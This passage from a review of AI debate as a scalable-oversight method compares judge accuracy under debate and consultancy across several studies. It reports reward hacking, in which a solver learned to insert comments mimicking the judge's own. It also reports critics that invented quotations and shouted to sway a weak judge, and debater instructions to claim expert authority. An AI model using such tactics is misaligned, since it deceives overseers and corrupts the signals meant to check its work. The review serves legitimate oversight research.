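| | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

On the COVID-19 claims, judges were 10 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. If the two methods were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time (*p* < 0.01). If the sessions were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 4 to 16 points, but it should be somewhat wider because each judge took part in several sessions. Debate's advantage was 15 points for judges with mainstream views and 5 points for skeptical judges, though the 5-point advantage could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.2).

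The 16-point rise in the newer study is also statistically significant (*p* = 0.028), but the debate group happened to start below 50 percent, the accuracy expected from guessing. If the debates had only led people to guess again, their accuracy would still have risen toward 50 percent. A second group's accuracy rose from 52 to 63 percent after its members read debates and before they discussed them with other people. New guesses therefore probably do not explain the whole effect, although the second group's rise was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The final accuracy figures for debate and consultancy differ by 9 points, with a margin of error of about 15 points.

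Rahman and colleagues also report how consultancy went wrong:

| Judge's first answer | Consultant argued for | Sessions | Judge correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | the right answer | 135 | 89.6% |
| Wrong | the right answer | 83 | 74.7% |
| Right | the wrong answer | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | the wrong answer | 90 | 18.9% |

About half the judges who started with the right answer gave it up when the consultant argued against it. Overall, consultants won 84 percent of the time when defending the truth and 63 percent when defending a falsehood. In the debates, the truthful side won 70 percent of the time and the untruthful side 30 percent. Defending the truth therefore raised a consultant's win rate by 21 percentage points and a debater's by 40. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) scores methods by a difference of this kind. When the true and false sides are assigned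 equally often, the difference depends only on the judge's accuracy, and it shows how much a speaker gains by arguing for the truth.

Consultancy also left judges overconfident. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (counted as 0 or 1), was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Lower is better, and a judge who always answered "50 percent" would have scored 0.25.

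AI judges benefited less. Carro and colleagues gave several models the same 100 questions, with each debate in both orders:

| AI judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after debate | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
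| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |

Most of these judges already knew the answers, so they could learn little from a debate, and it could still mislead them. Claude Sonnet 4 did no better with a consultant than with a debate, and its accuracy fell from 84.4 to 76.6 percent with the consultant. The researchers also instructed models to start from a false belief about the topic. After the debates, Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered some accuracy and Claude Sonnet 4 lost a little more. A judge given a false belief may only be acting out its instructions, so this result is weak evidence of how a model corrects its real errors.

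Debate did better in earlier experiments where the judge lacked information. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes the usual design. The debaters have read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, and the judge, who has not read it, must answer a question about it.

Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer questions about a text hidden from them. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that longer debates beat consultancy, but only with skilled human debaters and not with GPT-4. Akbir Khan and colleagues obtained gains with AI debaters in 2024. Researchers at Google DeepMind, also in 2024, gave judges tasks with no hidden text and found that judges did not consistently do better with debate than when they answered alone. Hidden text accounts for some of the earlier gains, because debaters could give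 the judge facts that were otherwise unavailable.

### When debaters choose their sides

A consultant that has to argue for the wrong answer half the time is a weak baseline for debate. A developer could instead let the consultant defend whichever answer it prefers, which may also make it more persuasive. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports this effect among debaters.

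*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compares debate with open consultancy, in which the speaker defends an answer of its own. In the debates, a proposer offers an answer and a critic says whether it agrees. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. The judge, always a weaker model, saw the whole problem and had to decide whether the answer was correct. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the judges, could solve 12.5 percent of the puzzles itself, while the model it judged could solve 62.5 percent.

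The score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge recognizes correct answers and how well she recognizes wrong ones. The last two columns compare debate with open consultancy.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in score | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | < 0.001 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | < 0.01 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | < 0.01 |
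| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 0.93 |

Debate can therefore help even when nobody has to lie. The size of the gain depends on how the judge is prompted, since a simpler prompt cut the first figure from 14.0 to 7.3 points. In the three successful pairings, the share of incorrect answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected correct answers about as often as before.

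In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also worked through the problem itself less often in debates. In a sample of gpt-oss-20B's correct verdicts, it had done so in 67 to 82 percent of consultancies but only 16 to 31 percent of debates. In the debate over three claims, a refutation settles the matter because the judge sees the disputed fact for herself. These judges often treated the critic's disagreement as testimony, which carries much less information. Both faults appeared in the same two pairings, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a later version that adds mathematics problems, describes the condition more simply, as a minimum level of judge ability.

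Where debate helped, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's. She was in effect adopting the critic's opinion. The critic was better informed and had no incentive to mislead her, because nobody had trained it to win.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to win debates. One copy of a Gemini 2.5 Flash model solved mathematics problems and another criticized the solutions. The judge, a smaller model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve 67 percent of the problems itself. It ruled eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of rulings in its favor, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

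Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions and attack only serious flaws. Early in training, these critics often conceded that a solution was right. By the end, the reward had led them to concede only rarely, and they behaved just like critics who were told to attack.

### Training with and without a critic

The training experiment also shows what happens when a system has many chances to find the judge's weak points. The table gives the highest accuracy the solver reached on problems outside its training set:

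| What determined the solver's reward | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge, who saw only the solution | 72.6% |
| The judge, who also saw a critique | 74.7% |
| A comparison with the true answer | 77.3% |

The gain of two points is small, although Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9 percent. After the peak, the solver trained without a critic kept earning higher rewards while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments that looked like the judge's own, and about 90 percent of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30 percent complete. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability could matter more than the extra two points, because a developer who has no answer key can't tell when to stop training.

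*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first study to report that training debaters makes judges more accurate. Its debaters argued for assigned answers to multiple-choice questions about a text. The newer result concerns the solver's own accuracy, which matters more if a developer later uses the system without a debate.

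### Replies, rebuttals and word limits

In the five-aspect debate, letting debater 2 hear the opening argument before answering cut the minimum number of mistakes from four and a half to three. The critic of a proposed answer has the same advantage, since it sees the answer first. In the three successful pairings in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, judges reached the same verdict with and without the speeches after the first criticism 94 to 99 percent of the time. An answer and one reply, the two arguments that Glazer and Rubinstein's judge can hear, produced nearly all the benefit of debate.

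A debater can also win for the wrong reason by speaking second. Earlier work had found that judges may favor the second speaker, so Carro and colleagues had their debaters write each round simultaneously. This removes the bias, and the debaters can still answer each other in the next round. Under a designed rule, the judge can account for speaking order when deciding which replies win, but a judge who goes by her own impression has no such correction.

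Double consultancy helps test whether debaters' replies to each other matter. The judge hears two consultants argue for opposite answers, but neither consultant sees the other's arguments. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), this was the strongest baseline in the study that introduced it. Part of debate's advantage over ordinary consultancy may therefore come from the judge hearing both sides.

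Rebuttals become more useful as the judge gets weaker. Kenton and colleagues found no benefit from letting the solver rebut the critic when they used their normal judge. They then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. Adding a critique made the weakened judge more reliable, and adding a rebuttal improved it further. With both, the solver was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a critique alone.

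Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested critiques and rebuttals without training any model. For each of 28 questions, it generated 50 solutions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 critiques of each solution, then used a weaker model's ratings to select among the solutions. Critiques generally made the selections more accurate. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further on programming problems and visual puzzles but reduced it on formal mathematical proofs. With so few questions, the differences between tasks may not hold up in a larger test.

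The length of each speech mattered as much as the number of speeches. In early runs without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to write longer and longer critiques, and soon won almost every time, apparently because the judge mistook length for substance. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped the judge from being swayed by length, though they may also have kept the critic from explaining subtle errors. In Glazer and Rubinstein's models, the purpose of a limit is instead to save the judge's time.

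### Quotations and bare assertions

Experiments that hide a story from the judge often let debaters show certified quotations from it. These quotations are hard evidence, because a debater can present a sentence only if it is in the story. But the debater still chooses which sentences to show, and a genuine passage can be misleading.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in the 2023 experiments with human consultants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to quote that evidence and can supply the missing context.

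The training experiment shows what can happen without certified quotations. Facing the handicapped judge, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and it put these claims in bold type and capital letters. The judge had both the problem and the solution and could have checked the claims, but it usually accepted them. When the solver was allowed a rebuttal, it also used capitals and accusations, although the judge began to pay more attention to the mathematics.

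A program could easily have caught an invented quotation by searching the solution for the quoted words. Such automatic checks would turn some bare assertions into hard evidence. They would not have helped in Carro and colleagues' study, where the debaters argued from general knowledge and had no shared text to quote. The studies differ in their tasks, models and judges, so comparing their accuracy figures can't isolate the effect of verified quotations.

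### Stronger debaters and weaker judges

*Confirmation bias* summarizes earlier experiments on consultancy, in which judges agreed more often with a stronger consultant whether or not it was right, so their accuracy fell. In debate, by contrast, Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that making both debaters more persuasive raised the judge's accuracy.

The gap in strength between the debaters and the judge also matters. Engels and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of both in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. As Elasky and colleagues describe the results, debate had the highest success rate of four kinds of oversight game at a given gap, but all four became less reliable as the overseen system grew stronger. Engels and colleagues caution that their setup assumes the debaters actually oppose each other.

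Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best with a medium-sized gap between judge and debaters. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters to learn from them, and the smallest models may have been too weak to follow them. The human judges do not fit this explanation well, since they presumably had the largest gap and gained the most. But people and AI models differ in many other ways, and the experiment did not vary the gap while keeping the kind of judge the same.

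Two experiments gave conflicting evidence on whether the critic has to improve along with the solver. Arcadia Alignment compared ordinary critiques with the ones most damaging to each solution and found no clear difference in the accuracy of the selected solutions. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic. The results may differ because of how much the solver could adapt. The solver has few chances to exploit a fixed critic when solutions are selected from an existing set of 50, while long training lets it discover tricks that no early solution contained. Arcadia Alignment notes that stronger selection might have revealed a benefit.

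Being able to identify the right answer doesn't guarantee that a critic can convince a judge of it. In a further test, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train one critic to say whether a solution was correct and another to convince the judge of the right verdict. The first became accurate, but the second improved slowly. Glazer and Rubinstein's debaters never face this difficulty, because the judge correctly sees whatever they show.

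### Persuasive skill without an opponent

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how well AI systems persuade people in ordinary conversation. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on UK policy, then exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader. The human persuaders included elite debaters, professional canvassers, and 87 amateurs who had come through a four-round tournament. The AI systems were more persuasive than the human experts.

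The result shows that AI systems can move opinions more than human experts do, and that a person who hears only one such system is at a disadvantage. It does not show that AI systems lead people away from the truth, because policy positions have no correct answers to check against. It also does not show what happens when an equally skilled opponent replies. Two persuasive debaters might cancel each other out, and the judge's accuracy would then depend on whether arguing for the truth gives a debater an advantage. The COVID-19 debates suggest that it can, though GPT-4o is a much weaker persuader than the newest systems.

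Competition doesn't necessarily push debaters toward evidence. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) evolved instructions for debaters whose judge could not see the text they were arguing about. Several of the instructions tell the debater to begin by presenting itself as an authority, and one recommends "positioning yourself as the leading expert in the field". Either side can make this claim and the judge has no way to test it, so it isn't evidence of who is right.

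### Combining several verdicts

A developer can also add a rule after the judges have read the debate. Carro and colleagues regrouped their human judges and determined each group's answer by vote. With majority voting, accuracy rose from 43.1 percent before the debates to 62.5 percent afterwards. With votes weighted by the judges' confidence, it rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Both gains were significant (*p* = 0.028), but the votes reuse individual judges' answers, so they are not independent evidence that debate works.

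Weighting by confidence makes sense because judges who read a debate were right 61 percent of the time overall, but 75 percent of the time when they put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Letting them talk to each other after the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent.

Discussion among copies of the same AI model was sometimes harmful. In panels of three that had to agree on a verdict, accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. In panels of seven that did not have to agree, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 16.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.6 percent for those in a wrong minority. In panels that mixed different models, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer less often than those in a wrong minority (11.1 versus 27.8 percent). The mixed panels also had more varied personas, so either difference could explain the improvement.

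These voting rules decide how to combine judgments, not which arguments should win. The experiments differ in how much they leave to the judge:

| Experiment | What settled the outcome |
|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, Elasky and colleagues | The judge's own reading |
| Kenton and colleagues | The average of eight readings by an AI judge |
| Carro and colleagues, group decisions | A vote or an agreed verdict |
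| Guan and Hou, prover-estimator training | A scoring rule, with an AI judge for the last claim |
| Glazer and Rubinstein's online test of limited liars | A published list of conditions |

None of them asked a judge to follow a rule like the three-mistake rule, in which the winner depends on which argument answers which.

### Laboratory games with hard evidence

In laboratory games, economists can calculate the best rule and compare it with what people do. In Burdea and colleagues' two-card experiment, the decision was also the judge's. The card she saw was always genuine, so her own decisions and the speakers' responses to them explain why she did worse than she would have under the best rule.

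These judges could see the whole problem and knew how the cards worked. A judge of an AI debate also has to evaluate open-ended arguments, so she may fall further short of the accuracy the evidence allows. But the card game had no opponent to point out exaggerations. The two kinds of experiment measure different parts of the problem, and neither combines a real opponent with a known best rule.

Lizzeri, Frechette and Perego, in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested how verifiable evidence interacts with commitment by the sender, the informed party. Without commitment, a sender who can prove what he knows ends up revealing everything, because the judge assumes the worst about silence. A sender who commits in advance can hide some results without arousing suspicion about the particular case, so commitment reduces what the judge learns. When messages cannot be verified, commitment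 increases what the judge learns, because the judge has little reason to believe a sender who has not committed to a plan. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor makes such a commitment when he chooses an investigation.

The participants responded to commitment in the directions the theory predicts, but the sizes of their responses fit the theory less well. Some senders with verifiable information revealed more than was in their interest, as if they had overlooked their power to commit. This makes a judge's task easier than the theory predicts, but an AI system trained for long enough to win might not reveal too much.
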